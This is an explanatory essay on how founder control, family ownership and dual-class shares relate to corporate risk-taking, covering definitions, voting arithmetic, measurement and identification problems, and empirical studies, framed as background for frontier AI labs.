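# Risk-taking in founder-led, family-controlled and dual-class companies, and what the evidence implies for frontier AI labs

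## Who controls a company, and how its risk-taking is measured

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors, and the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so control depends on who has the votes. In some companies, thousands of investors each hold a small stake, none of them has much reason to watch the managers, and the managers run the business largely as they see fit. In others, one person or one family has enough votes to settle most questions alone. Economists have asked for decades whether companies of the second kind take more risks, invent more, or break the law more often. The same question now arises about frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of them answer to a founder or a single dominant owner.

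The picture of scattered owners and unaccountable managers comes from Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, which shaped the field for two generations. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, tested this picture on the twenty largest listed companies in each of 27 mostly rich economies. They traced each large stake through any intermediate companies to whoever ultimately controlled the votes. Only 36% of the companies were widely held, meaning they had no controlling shareholder. Families or individuals controlled another 30% and governments 18%. Studies in this literature usually use widely held firms as the comparison group, but such firms are not typical of large companies outside countries with very good legal protection for small shareholders.

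La Porta and his co-authors set the threshold for control at 20% of the votes, reasoning that a shareholder with 20% can usually control a company when no one else has a large stake. They also tried 10%. Both thresholds are judgment calls, and the choice determines which companies count as controlled.

### Founders, families and unequal votes

A founder CEO is a chief executive who founded or co-founded the company. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, read the filings of 2,327 large American companies and found that a founder was CEO in 10.6% of company-years between 1992 and 2002. He did not count heirs, or executives who had acquired the company in a buyout, as founders. Some cases required judgement. For example, he counted Warren Buffett as the founder of Berkshire Hathaway, a textile company when Buffett bought it, because Buffett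 turned it into a completely different business.

"Family firm" is a much looser term. In *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?*, Villalonga and Amit (2005) apply it to any company where the founder, or a relative by blood or marriage, is a director, an executive or an owner of at least 5% of the shares. By that definition, 37% of the companies in their Fortune 500 sample are family firms. The share falls to 19% if a later generation must also have taken over, and to 7% if several relatives must be involved as well. In *What is a Family Firm and Why Does It Matter?*, Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra (2025) counted 29 different definitions in 122 papers.

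Whether a company counts as a family firm depends on the test used, as their three examples show. The luxury house Hermès passes nearly any test, since more than 70 relatives own about 70% of it and a sixth-generation descendant runs it. The Suzuki family has for decades owned less than 1% of the Japanese carmaker Suzuki but has kept the top job through adopted sons-in-law, so an ownership threshold would exclude it. Microsoft was a family firm by La Porta and colleagues' definition because Bill Gates held 23.7% of the votes in the mid-1990s, although no heir was in prospect and none of his children has ever had a role there. Such a company is better called a lone-founder firm, meaning one that a founder leads or controls, with no relatives among its owners or managers.

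The definition of a family firm can change a study's findings. According to a review chapter in *The SAGE Handbook of Family Business* (2020), the relation that Villalonga and Amit measured between family involvement and company performance switches from positive to negative when the definition excludes founder-led firms.

The third form, the dual-class firm, has two or more kinds of share with different voting power. The shares with more votes often belong to a founder, but they need not. When Intel listed its subsidiary Mobileye in 2022, Intel kept every ten-vote share and roughly 99% of the votes. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, report that the proportion of American companies going public with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. A founder was chief executive at 47% of the dual-class companies when they listed, compared with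 38% of the others. Because more companies listed with equal votes over the period, most founder-led companies still listed with one vote per share.

Half of the family firms in Villalonga and Amit's sample also used such devices to give the family a larger share of votes than of ownership, while large shareholders did so in only 13% of nonfamily firms. In a separate paper, Amit and Villalonga traced the gap between families' votes and ownership mainly to dual-class stock and voting agreements. A sample of "family firms" therefore normally includes founder CEOs and dual-class companies, and a result attributed to one of these features may be due entirely to another.

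### Two conflicts of interest

Most of the theory starts from two conflicts over money. The first, which Villalonga and Amit call Agency Problem I, is between managers and shareholders. In a widely held firm, managers spend shareholders' money. They may slack, overpay themselves, expand the firm for their own benefit, or avoid a good but risky project because they could lose their jobs if it fails. No single shareholder gains enough from stopping them to make the effort worthwhile.

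A large shareholder eases the conflict between managers and owners, since someone who owns a third of the company receives a third of the gains from better management. But the same person can use control at the expense of the smaller owners, which is Agency Problem II. What the controller gains and does not share is called the private benefits of control. These can be perks, status, contracts with the controller's other businesses, or the pursuit of a personal aim. Villalonga and Amit argue that the size of this problem depends on who the large shareholder is. A bank or a fund would have to divide the private benefits among its own many owners, so it has little reason to extract them or to watch the managers closely. An individual or a family has strong reasons to do both. Voting control also brings entrenchment, meaning that those in charge are protected from removal whether their judgment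 is good or bad.

La Porta and colleagues concluded that the second conflict is the main one in large companies around the world. Villalonga, Amit and colleagues (2015), in *Governance of Family Firms*, add a third, between shareholders and creditors, and note that finance research on family firms has largely ignored it. All three conflicts are among people who finance or run the company, so none of them covers outsiders the company might harm, such as people living downwind of its factory.

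### The arithmetic of ten-vote shares

An owner's cash-flow rights are their share of the company's profits and value. The wedge is the gap between an owner's share of the votes and their cash-flow rights.

Suppose a company has one-vote and ten-vote shares, and the founder holds all of the ten-vote shares and nothing else. Write *x* for the founder's fraction of the equity. The founder casts 10*x* votes, everyone else together casts 1 − *x*, and the founder's share of the total is

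$$\frac{10x}{10x + 1 - x} = \frac{10x}{1 + 9x}$$

The founder has a majority of the votes when 10*x* exceeds 1 − *x*, which means *x* must exceed 1/11, or about 9.09%. With *k* votes per share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), so twenty-vote shares would bring it below 5%.

| Founder's share of equity | Founder's share of votes | Wedge (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | 18 |
| 5% | 34% | 29 |
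| 9.1% | 50% | 41 |
| 24% | 76% | 52 |
| 42% | 88% | 46 |

A founder with a 2.5% stake reaches the threshold at which La Porta and colleagues would call the company controlled. The wedge between voting power and ownership is widest at a stake of about 24% and narrows after that, because ownership then rises faster than voting power. At the 9.1% threshold, the founder can outvote all the other shareholders combined and keeps all the private benefits of the position, but bears only about nine cents of each dollar the company loses.

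The formula overstates an insider's share of the votes when other insiders also hold ten-vote shares. This is the case at SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 with one-vote shares for the public and ten-vote shares for insiders. Elon Musk has about 42% of the cash-flow rights, which would give him 88% of the votes under the formula. Adams and Ferreira put his actual share at more than 80%. If other insiders' ten-vote shares made up a fraction *y* of the equity, the denominator would become 1 + 9(*x* + *y*), and a *y* of 5% would reduce Musk's share of the votes to 80%.

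Like unequal shares, a pyramid can give an owner a larger share of a company's votes than of its profits. In a pyramid, an owner controls one company that in turn holds a stake in another. Peter Munk had 79.7% of the votes but 7.3% of the capital of a holding company, Horsham, which owned 16.3% of the mining company Barrick Gold. Faccio, Marchica and Mura, in *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, use the standard convention for such chains, in which the owner's votes equal the smallest voting stake in the chain and the cash-flow rights equal the product of the ownership stakes. This gives Munk 16.3% of the votes in Barrick and about 1.2% of its profits. He was also chairman and chief executive of both companies. La Porta and colleagues remark that he evidently controlled Barrick, but they classify it as widely held because the 16.3% stake is below their 20% threshold.

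### Three things called risk

In finance papers, companies that "take more risk" are nearly always those whose profits or share prices swing more. Part of any swing follows the whole market, and the rest is firm-specific risk. An investor with hundreds of holdings can average out the firm-specific part, but an owner with everything in one company is fully exposed to it. Taking more risk in this sense does not imply wrongdoing. Faccio and colleagues chose variable profits as their main measure partly because earlier research had linked them to faster long-run economic growth, and they treat an owner's reluctance to take risks as harmful to society.

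A second meaning is the risk of breaking the law, such as by falsifying accounts, not paying tax or fixing prices. The third is the risk of harming people who neither own the company nor trade with it, which economists call an externality.

Volatile profits, harm to outsiders and rule-breaking don't always go together. A plant that discharges waste into a river every year may report unusually smooth profits, partly because it doesn't buy filters. A biotechnology company that depends on a single drug has extremely volatile profits, but if the drug fails to work in a well-run trial, nobody outside the company is worse off. A company can also do harm without breaking a rule, for example by polluting within the terms of its permit, and a late tax filing breaks a rule but does hardly any harm. Most of the evidence concerns volatile profits, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about harm or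 rule-breaking without a reason to think they are linked.

### How researchers measure them

The usual measure of risk-taking is the standard deviation of industry-adjusted return on assets over five years. Faccio and colleagues divide a company's earnings before interest and tax by its total assets, subtract the average for the same narrow industry and country in the same year, and take the standard deviation of the differences. For example, if a company returns 14, 2, 10, −3 and 12% over five years, and its industry averages 8, 6, 7, 5 and 9%, the differences are 6, −4, 3, −8 and 3 points, and their standard deviation is about 5.8 points. The mean in their panel of European companies is 4.85. A company whose return rose and fell exactly with its industry's average would score zero, even in a volatile industry.

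That subtraction is meant to separate insiders' choices from the effects of the business cycle, but it also removes the effect of choosing to enter a volatile industry. The measure also can't be used to distinguish boldness from incompetence, since badly run companies have erratic profits too. Faccio and colleagues include the level of profitability in their regressions for this reason. Managers can also smooth reported earnings. Finally, a company needs five years of accounts to get a score, so the data exclude any company that risks everything and fails in its third year.

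Risk can also be measured from share prices, without relying on accounting figures. Villalonga and Amit fit a line relating five years of a company's monthly returns to those of the S&P 500. The line's slope, called beta, measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and the scatter around the line measures firm-specific risk. This method works only for listed companies, and its results reflect investors' changing opinions as well as the company's decisions.

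Survival is a cruder measure of risk-taking, but it is harder to manipulate. Its weakness is that companies also disappear without failing, and a count of all disappearances would mostly capture acquisitions and mergers. Of the 372 founder CEOs in Fahlenbrach's sample, 19% left it because another company acquired or merged with theirs, and only 4% because of bankruptcy.

Research spending measures how much a company bets on new technology before the result is known. Companies differ in what they book as research, and a large budget may be wasted. To measure the result, researchers count patents and weight each one by how often later patents cite it, because most patents are worth little and citations roughly indicate which ones mattered. Recent patents have had less time to collect citations, and companies in some industries prefer secrecy to patenting, so researchers have to compare patents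 within the same year and field.

Studies of corporate law-breaking usually rely on recorded violations, such as fines, enforcement cases and forced corrections of accounts. The number recorded is the number committed multiplied by the chance of detection. If a tenth of the companies in each of two groups cheat, and the regulator catches 30% of the cheats in one group and 20% in the other, the first group's recorded violation rate will be 50% higher even though both groups cheat equally often. Detection rates may differ in this way between founder-led companies and others. *Patrolling the Securities Laws* uses data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to model which founder-CEO firms the agency chooses to investigate.

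### Why a raw comparison misleads

Founder-led and family firms are concentrated in different industries. Fahlenbrach found founders in charge in 26.4% of company-years in electronic equipment and 22.2% in computers, compared with 10.6% overall. In Villalonga and Amit's sample, family firms made up all of the observations in apparel and 92% in printing and publishing, but only 14% in chemicals. *Revisiting Family Firms* describes founder-CEO firms as typically low in profit and high in research spending, and family-run firms as the reverse. A comparison of their averages that ignores industry would therefore largely compare electronics with publishing.

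Differences of this kind, which existed before the ownership form and which it did not cause, are selection effects. Fitzgerald (2022), in *'Til death do us part*, writes the problem out. Let *y*(1) be a company's outcome with a founder CEO, *y*(0) its outcome with a hired one, and *F* = 1 mark the companies that actually have a founder. The observed gap between the two groups of companies is then

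$$\underbrace{E[y(1)|F{=}1] - E[y(0)|F{=}1]}_{\text{effect of the founder}} + \underbrace{E[y(0)|F{=}1] - E[y(0)|F{=}0]}_{\text{selection}}$$

where *E* stands for an average. Say profit volatility averages 8 points at founder-led companies and 5 at the rest, and the founder-led ones would have scored 7 under hired managers. The raw gap is 3 points, of which the founders account for 1. The trouble is that nobody ever observes the 7.

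Performance also affects whether founders stay in the job, which biases any comparison of founder-led companies with others at a single point in time. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance*, separated this effect from founders' effect on performance in Fortune 500 companies. They found that good performance made a founder less likely to remain chief executive, perhaps because founders prefer to hand over when the company is in good shape. The comparison would then understate what founders contribute, rather than overstate it as one might expect.

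Studies of large listed companies also leave out founders whose gambles failed early, before their companies could grow large and list. No statistical adjustment to data on the surviving companies can recover these missing cases.

### What the repairs can and cannot do

The simplest correction is to compare companies of the same size, age and industry. This accounts only for differences the researcher can observe. It would miss, for example, a promising technology that only the founder knows about, which might explain both the heavy spending and the founder's decision to stay.

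Sudden deaths provide better evidence, because a founder's heart attack is unrelated to the company's future orders. Fitzgerald collected more than 200 cases in which the founder CEO of a listed American company died or left because of serious illness. He paired each company with one in the same industry that had similar total assets and kept its founder, then compared how the two groups changed. This cancels out fixed differences between the paired companies and shocks that hit both.

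When a founder dies, the company loses its boss, but the founder's block of votes may also be broken up, since founders are often large shareholders. It is therefore unclear which loss explains what happens next. Adams and colleagues cite an older finding that share prices tended to rise when a founder died suddenly. The researchers who found this suggested that founders had been taking a larger share of the profits than a hired successor would. Another economist thought investors expected a fight for control because the founder's block of shares might be broken up. Evidence from deaths also covers only companies whose founder was still in charge, and it mixes the effect of having a different boss with the turmoil of an unplanned handover.

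Successions within a family offer a related test. Faccio and colleagues examine whether a company becomes more cautious when control passes to an heir who has fewer other investments than the previous owner. The timing of the succession is close to random when the previous owner dies, but may not be when the owner retires. In both cases, the heir also differs from the previous owner in age, skill and temperament, which could affect the company's risk-taking too.

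An instrumental variable is an outside fact that affects who runs the company but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. The researcher uses only the part of founder status that this fact predicts. Adams and colleagues used the proportion of a company's founders who have died and the number of people who founded it. Fahlenbrach used whether the company bore a founder's name when it went public and whether it was incorporated before 1940, in which case he assumed that its founders were dead by the 1990s, when his data begin. Researchers can easily check that an instrument affects founder status, but they mostly have to argue that it doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. Companies from before 1940 are old, for example, and may be cautious for reasons unrelated to an absent founder, so the method's credibility depends on how well the researcher can show that all such reasons have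 been accounted for.

Firm fixed effects compare each company with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything permanent about it, such as a bold culture or a risky line of business. They can measure the effect of having a founder CEO only from companies that switch between a founder and another CEO. Only 50 of the 321 companies in Adams and colleagues' sample had a founder CEO at any point, and so few of them switched that Adams and colleagues left fixed effects out, because a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Fixed effects also don't account for anything else that changes when the CEO does. For example, a founder may leave because the company's best opportunities have run out.

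Faccio and colleagues, who tried most of these methods on one question, concede that "none of these steps perfectly addresses endogeneity", the economists' word for these problems. They rest their case on the agreement between the different methods. Even that agreement is hard to get for dual-class shares, because a company usually writes its voting structure into its charter before it lists and seldom changes it afterwards. This leaves few switches to study, and a founder's death need not alter the charter. Adams and Ferreira do not attempt a causal estimate from their own data. Reeb (2026), in *The Wrong Comparison*, argues that the case for restricting such shares depends on the choice of comparison group.

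## Owners whose wealth is tied up in one company

Suppose a company can take on a project that will either raise its value by 60% or cut it by 50%, with equal odds. The company gains 5% on average, so a shareholder who cares only about the average wants the project. An owner who also dislikes risk may want to stop it if much of their wealth is in the company.

### The same gamble for two owners

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which converts a person's wealth into a number for how well off they are. One common choice is the logarithm of wealth, under which halving your wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, an owner with this utility function accepts a gamble with two equally likely outcomes if the outcomes, each written as a multiple of current wealth, have a product above 1.

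An owner with 90% of their wealth in the company ends up with 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54 times their current wealth if the project succeeds, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 times if it fails. The product is 0.847, so this owner refuses. For them, taking on the project is as bad as a certain loss of 8% of their wealth. For an owner with 5% in the company, the outcomes are 1.03 and 0.975 and the product is 1.004, so this owner accepts.

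If *w* is the fraction of the owner's wealth in the company, the product is

$$(1 + 0.6w)(1 - 0.5w) = 1 + 0.1w - 0.3w^2$$

The benefit, 0.1*w*, grows in proportion to *w*, while the penalty for risk, 0.3*w*², grows with its square. The owner therefore accepts only if *w* is below one third. The last column below shows how much success would have to add to the company's value for each owner to risk the 50% loss.

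| Wealth in the company | After success | After failure | Product | Gain required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 0.975 | 1.004 | 51% |
| 33% | 1.20 | 0.83 | 1.000 | 60% |
| 69% | 1.41 | 0.66 | 0.926 | 76% |
| 90% | 1.54 | 0.55 | 0.847 | 91% |

The 69% row in the table is based on an estimate, cited in *The Family Firm Ownership Puzzle* (Anderson, Karim and colleagues, 2021), that the richest founding families in the S&P 500 have more than 69% of their wealth in the family company. The conventional advice is to sell and diversify, and standard models can't explain why families keep stakes this large. One possible explanation is that people who keep such stakes mind risk less than the models assume, in which case they would also accept some gambles that the table shows them refusing.

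The test assumes that the project doesn't affect the owner's other wealth. Lyandres, Marchica and colleagues (2015), in *Owners' portfolio diversification and firm investment*, drop that assumption. In their model the owner dislikes variance in total wealth, which is

$$(\lambda K\sigma)^2 + (xs)^2 + 2\rho(\lambda K\sigma)(xs)$$

Here *λ* is the fraction of the company that the owner holds, *Kσ* is the volatility of the company's cash flow, *x* is the money the owner has invested elsewhere, *s* is the volatility of the return on that money, and *ρ* is the correlation between that return and the company's cash flow. If the owner of a carmaker puts all their other money into parts suppliers, *ρ* is high, and spreading the money across many suppliers gives little protection.

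Logarithmic utility assumes that willingness to gamble depends only on the fraction of wealth at stake, so a billionaire with 90% of his wealth in one company refuses the same proportional gambles as a shopkeeper with 90% in a shop. This assumption is doubtful for very rich AI founders. The calculation also includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company bears it through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Because of limited liability, shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the calculation leaves out any losses beyond that. This matters most in heavily indebted companies such as banks.

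### European owners and their other holdings

To test the prediction, Faccio and colleagues reconstructed the shareholdings of the largest owner of each of 46,691 European companies with accounts from 1999 to 2007. Nearly 95% of the companies were unlisted, and about two thirds of the observations came from Britain, France and Spain. They excluded financial companies and any company with a government shareholder. The largest shareholder had 64% of the votes on average, enough to decide what the company invests in.

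The study measured diversification in three ways. The first was the number of companies in which the owner held shares, on a logarithmic scale, which overstates the diversification of someone with a fortune in one company and small stakes in nine others. The second was the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared fractions of the portfolio in each holding, so a single holding scores 1 and four equal holdings score 0.25. The third was how closely share prices in the company's industry moved with the owner's whole portfolio. None of the measures includes bonds, property or shares in companies outside Europe.

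The median owner held shares in one company, and the average was four. But the average Herfindahl score is about what an owner would get with 91% of their money in one company and 3% in each of three others. The owner with 90% at stake therefore resembles a typical large shareholder in Europe. A few owners were far more diversified, with stakes in as many as 972 companies.

Companies with more diversified owners had more volatile profits, after adjusting for size, age, debt, profitability, growth, industry, country and the size of the owner's stake. Moving from the first quartile of diversification (an owner with one company) to the third (an owner with nine) was associated with a rise in volatility of 7.52% of the mean, averaged across the study's regressions. For a typical company, volatility would rise from about 5.4 to 5.8 points. Of the characteristics the study measured, only company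 size made a larger difference, and that difference was more than twice as large.

An owner's taste for risk might explain both the broad portfolio and the volatile profits, so Faccio and colleagues compared each owner only with themselves at other times. The rise in profit volatility was then 5.36%. With the other two measures of diversification, it was 3 to 4% and statistically weaker.

The effect was also concentrated in unlisted companies, where the coefficient on the number of holdings was 0.212, compared with about 0.02 in listed companies. Faccio and colleagues had expected a weaker effect in listed companies because controlling families are less likely to run them. Most studies of founders and dual-class shares cover listed companies, so the 7.52% figure is a limited guide to the companies in those studies.

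### Successions, acquisitions and instruments

Faccio and colleagues found 84 family successions with five years of accounts both before and after. The heirs held an average of 3.8 companies, slightly fewer than their predecessors' 4.1, and volatility fell from 4.09 to 3.50 points after the succession. At similar companies without a succession, volatility rose from 4.02 to 4.37 points. The difference between the two changes was of borderline statistical significance.

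Volatility fell, as the theory predicts, but by far more than the paper's main regression can explain. Going from 4.1 companies to 3.8 should lower volatility by roughly 0.02 points, based on the regression's coefficient, but it fell by 0.59. Most of the change probably has some other cause, such as the heirs' temperament.

Among 2,185 owners who added companies worth at least a tenth of their share portfolio, volatility at the companies they already held rose from 5.00 to 5.51 points. This is good evidence against the idea that owners simply buy companies that suit their taste for risk, since volatility at the older holdings should then have stayed the same. However, the test has no comparison group, and owners who are inclined to buy companies may also be inclined to expand the ones they have.

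The instrument was the average diversification of the largest owners of other companies in the same country and industry. It produced an estimate nine times as large as the simple comparison did, which would mean that having an owner with nine companies instead of one raises volatility by about 70%. That effect seems implausibly large. More likely, some industries are risky by nature and attract diversified investors. The volatility measure subtracts an industry's average profit but not its usual spread of profits, and these regressions leave out the adjustments for industry and country. To rule out effects of local competition, Faccio and colleagues also used the holdings of British owners as an instrument for companies in the same industry elsewhere in Europe, and got even larger estimates.

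Companies with diversified owners were also less likely to survive for five years. Only 45% of all the companies survived by this measure, so the non-survivors probably include many that merged or dropped out of the database.

All of these tests point in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but the most believable estimates are small. The large ones come from tests that don't rule out other causes.

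### Why large stakes don't reliably mean low risk

Earlier researchers rarely knew what else an owner held, so they used the size of the owner's stake as a proxy for how diversified the owner was. John, Litov and Yeung (2008), as reported by Faccio and colleagues, found no significant relation between the largest shareholder's cash-flow rights and the company's risk-taking. This doesn't refute the portfolio theory, because stake size is only loosely related to diversification. In the European data, the correlation between the size of an owner's stake and the owner's number of holdings was −0.31.

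Stake size also has its own effect: among owners with equally diversified portfolios, those with larger stakes had companies with more volatile profits. But owners with larger stakes also tend to be less diversified, which has the opposite effect, so a study that measures only stake size could easily find no effect. Paligorova (2010), also cited by Faccio and colleagues, found that larger stakes were associated with more risk only in companies belonging to a business group, where the owner has other companies to fall back on.

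Family firms are less cautious than their owners' concentrated wealth would suggest. In *Founding-Family Ownership, Corporate Diversification, and Firm Leverage*, Anderson and Reeb (2003) expected founding families at large American companies to reduce risk by diversifying the business or borrowing less. They found that family firms were less diversified than other companies and borrowed about as much, and that family ownership was unrelated to the risk of the companies' shares. Faccio and colleagues describe the same study as finding higher operating risk, meaning risk in the business itself, where founding families held large blocks of shares.

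Families may keep a company focused despite their dislike of risk, for example because they want to stay in control. *Family Firm Heterogeneity and Corporate Policy* reports that family ownership and family management have opposite effects on how much a company diversifies, so an average across all family firms can hide both effects.

Caution may be easier to detect in risks that owners can reduce without much sacrifice. Anderson, Bergbrant and colleagues (2023) note in *Are founding families less willing to bear risk?* that earlier studies had failed to find the caution that theory predicts. They looked instead at exposure to exchange rates, which a family can reduce fairly easily, without giving up a product or a factory. This exposure was lower in family firms, whether a descendant or an outsider ran the company. Turning down a large and promising project would be a greater sacrifice,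 so the finding is only weak evidence that a family would do so.

Other large shareholders also affect how much risk a company takes. Mishra (2011), in *Multiple Large Shareholders and Corporate Risk Taking*, studied 1,686 companies in nine East Asian economies. Companies with a dominant shareholder took less risk, but those where other large shareholders also had substantial votes took more, especially if the dominant shareholder was a family. Mishra argues that the other large shareholders stop the dominant one from avoiding risk at their expense. Another possible explanation is that large investors prefer to buy into companies that already take risks. Rossetto, Selmane and Staglianò (2023), in *Ownership concentration and firm risk*, also treat mid-sized shareholders as a factor in how concentrated ownership relates to risk.

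### Investing less, or investing more safely

An owner who wants less risk can choose safer projects or invest less. Lyandres and colleagues modelled both choices together and found that in a company that can raise all the money it needs, a more diversified owner picks riskier projects and invests more. But lenders ration credit to risky borrowers, so a company short of funds can borrow and invest less if its owner picks riskier projects. An undiversified owner of such a company therefore invests more than a diversified one would, but in safer projects.

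They tested this on 162,688 European companies between 1999 and 2010, treating listed companies as able to raise money and unlisted ones as short of it. Average investment was 10.9% of assets. Listed companies whose owner had nine holdings invested about 0.8 percentage points more than those whose owner had one. Among unlisted companies, those whose owner had nine holdings invested less, as predicted, but by less than 0.1 points.

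The acquisition test gave larger numbers. When owners made a purchase worth at least half of their existing portfolio, investment rose from 10.6% to 14.8% of assets at 97 listed companies they already held and fell from 7.7% to 7.1% at 2,357 unlisted ones. Neither change is statistically significant at the 5% level.

These results suggest that the owner's portfolio matters in listed companies, although Faccio and colleagues found almost no effect on the volatility of those companies' profits. They also suggest that a company's total investment is an unreliable measure of its caution, since an undiversified owner may spend heavily on safe projects.

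### Hired managers are cautious too

The owner with 90% at stake makes a company unusually cautious only if a widely held company would have accepted the same project. Its shareholders might well favor the project, since most of them have many other investments. But the managers decide, and they may turn it down too because, as Mishra points out, steadier profits make their jobs safer.

The earlier arithmetic shows how strong this motive can be. A hired chief executive with 5% of their wealth in the company's shares, counting future pay as wealth, accepts the project if their job is safe. If failure means dismissal, and dismissal costs them even 0.5% of their wealth, the product becomes 1.03 × 0.970 = 0.999, and they refuse. If dismissal costs them more than about 15%, they dislike the project more than the owner with 90% of their wealth in the company does.

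Amihud and Lev (1981) provided early evidence that managers act this way. According to Faccio and colleagues, Amihud and Lev found that companies with a large shareholder were less likely to buy businesses in other industries, a typical way of smoothing profits. Where there was no large shareholder, managers apparently spent shareholders' money on diversification that shareholders could have got for themselves by buying shares in both companies.

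Later researchers studied what managers do when the threat of a takeover recedes. Hostile bidders usually replace the people in charge, so the threat keeps managers in check. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) tested whether managers without this threat prefer a "quiet life", and linked weak governance to underinvestment. Low (2009) studied two 1995 court decisions that made it easier for boards to fight off bidders in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. After the decisions, risk fell at Delaware companies, particularly those with staggered boards, where only some directors come up for election each year, so a bidder can't replace them all at once.

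Low found that managers took less risk when their jobs were protected, which conflicts with the idea that they avoid risk for fear of dismissal. In *The Interactive Influence of External and Internal Governance on Risk Taking*, Garfinkel, Kim and Lee (2013) re-examined the same court decisions and split chief executives by age. Once protected, those over 50 reduced the volatility of their companies' shares, while those aged 50 or under increased it. Both explanations therefore seem to be right for different people, with managers near retirement using the protection to take things easy and younger ones with a reputation to build using it to take chances.

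The younger executives benefited from the risks they took. Their companies' shares did unusually well over the next five years, and among those who left, the ones who had taken more risk were more likely to get an executive job elsewhere. But the younger executives took more risk only in industries where most chief executives were older, perhaps because boldness stood out there.

Boards can also encourage managers to take more risk by paying them in stock options. Options gain value when the share price becomes more volatile, because the holder profits from a large rise and can let the option lapse after a fall. In Garfinkel and colleagues' sample, a 1% rise in volatility increased the chief executive's wealth by $63,000 on average, while a 1% fall in the share price reduced it by $635,000. Chief executives therefore had some incentive to take risks, but a much stronger one to avoid losses.

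### Owners compared with managers

Studies by Faccio and colleagues and by Lyandres and colleagues compare large owners with one another. Their results indicate that an owner with one company is more cautious than an owner with nine, but don't show whether either is more cautious than a hired manager. Anderson and Reeb come closer to that comparison and found no difference in share risk. Mishra found less risk in companies with a dominant shareholder, but those companies were in East Asia, where the law often protects small shareholders poorly and a dominant owner is freer to act in their own interest.

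Concentrated ownership should therefore lower risk mainly when the owner has little wealth elsewhere, no other large shareholder pushes back, and a hired manager would have been fairly bold, for example because they are young or hold many stock options. An owner may be no more cautious than an older manager who is hard to remove, since both would turn down a risky project. An owner with many other companies is likely to be bolder than a hired manager. So is an owner who can't be dismissed, if the manager would lose their job after a failure and the project is small relative to the owner's wealth.

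The size of the project matters a great deal. If the original gamble were a tenth as large, raising the company's value by 6% or cutting it by 5%, the product for the owner with 90% of their wealth in the company would be 1.054 × 0.955 = 1.007, and they would accept. Concentrated wealth therefore gives an owner reason to refuse projects that could halve the company's value, but little reason to refuse a new product line or a modest research programme.

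## Founders as chief executives

Fahlenbrach found that founder-led companies had more volatile shares than others, with average volatility of 49.8% compared with 38.4%. Part of this gap arises because the founder-led companies were smaller and much younger. But a gap remains when researchers compare similar companies, so something seems to outweigh the caution that founders' concentrated wealth should produce. Founders can often act without anyone else's agreement, they may overrate their chances of success, and people who start companies may mind risk less than most.

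### Decisions nobody can veto

Suppose every executive recognises a good project 80% of the time and mistakes a bad one for a good one 30% of the time. A founder who decides alone accepts 80% of the good projects and 30% of the bad. If a second executive must also agree, and the two make their mistakes independently, the company accepts 64% of the good projects and only 9% of the bad. Whether this raises average profit depends on how common and how costly bad projects are. Either way, the company with a single decision-maker will have more big successes and more big failures. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed this argument in 1986, and it holds even if every executive is competent and unselfish.

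The same logic applies when executives compromise, for example on how large a factory to build. Say each person's estimate of the right size has a typical error of *σ*, and the errors are independent. If the chief executive's view has weight *w* and the other *n* − 1 executives share the rest equally, the typical error of the decision is

$$\sigma\sqrt{w^2 + \frac{(1-w)^2}{n-1}}$$

Five executives with an equal say have a typical error of 0.45*σ*. If the chief executive's view counts for 60% of the decision, the typical error is 0.63*σ*, and a chief executive who decides alone has a typical error of *σ*. The benefit of a group shrinks if its members tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if a founder hired people who think alike.

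Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested this idea on 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, using data from 1992 to 1999. Their three signs of a powerful chief executive were being a founder, being the only executive on the board, and also holding the other top titles. They removed the part of each company's monthly share return that followed the market, then tested whether the remainder was larger, in either direction, under powerful chief executives. They adjusted for industry, debt, the company's size and age, and the chief executive's shareholding and time in the job.

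The remainder averaged 6.5 percentage points a month and was 1.2 points larger under a founder, a difference of 18.5%. When Adams and her co-authors measured how much each company's returns varied over the whole period, founder-led companies were about 22% more volatile. Being the only executive on the board raised the monthly remainder by 4.6%, and holding several titles had no reliable effect. Founder status had the largest effect of the three but is the hardest to interpret, because founders differ from hired managers in more than their power. The two signs that isolate power better had small effects.

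The best evidence for the power explanation comes from differences between industries. Adams and colleagues used ratings, based on experts' judgments, of how much freedom managers have in each industry. In industries where managers had a lot of freedom, such as industrial machinery, all three signs of power were associated with more volatile share returns, although the result for titles was weak. In industries where managers had little freedom, such as petroleum products, none of the three had a detectable effect. We would expect this pattern if the chief executive's own decisions cause the volatility.

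It made no difference whether the chief executive helped to choose the directors. Adams and her co-authors suggest that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information and take little part in day-to-day decisions. If so, the people who moderate a chief executive's decisions are mainly other senior executives, and adding independent directors to a founder's board may do little to narrow the spread of results.

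### Why a wider spread matters

Adams and her co-authors also combined the three signs of power into one measure and compared the top fifth of companies with the bottom fifth. Average returns, after subtracting the market's contribution, were spread twice as widely among the companies with the most powerful chief executives, which included both the best and the worst performers.

A wider spread of returns makes a very bad result much more likely, even if the average stays the same. Suppose two companies have normally distributed annual returns that average zero, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points at one and 30 at the other.

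| Loss worse than | Standard deviation of 20 points | Standard deviation of 30 points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.9% | 25.2% | 1.6 |
| 40% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 4 |
| 60% | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |

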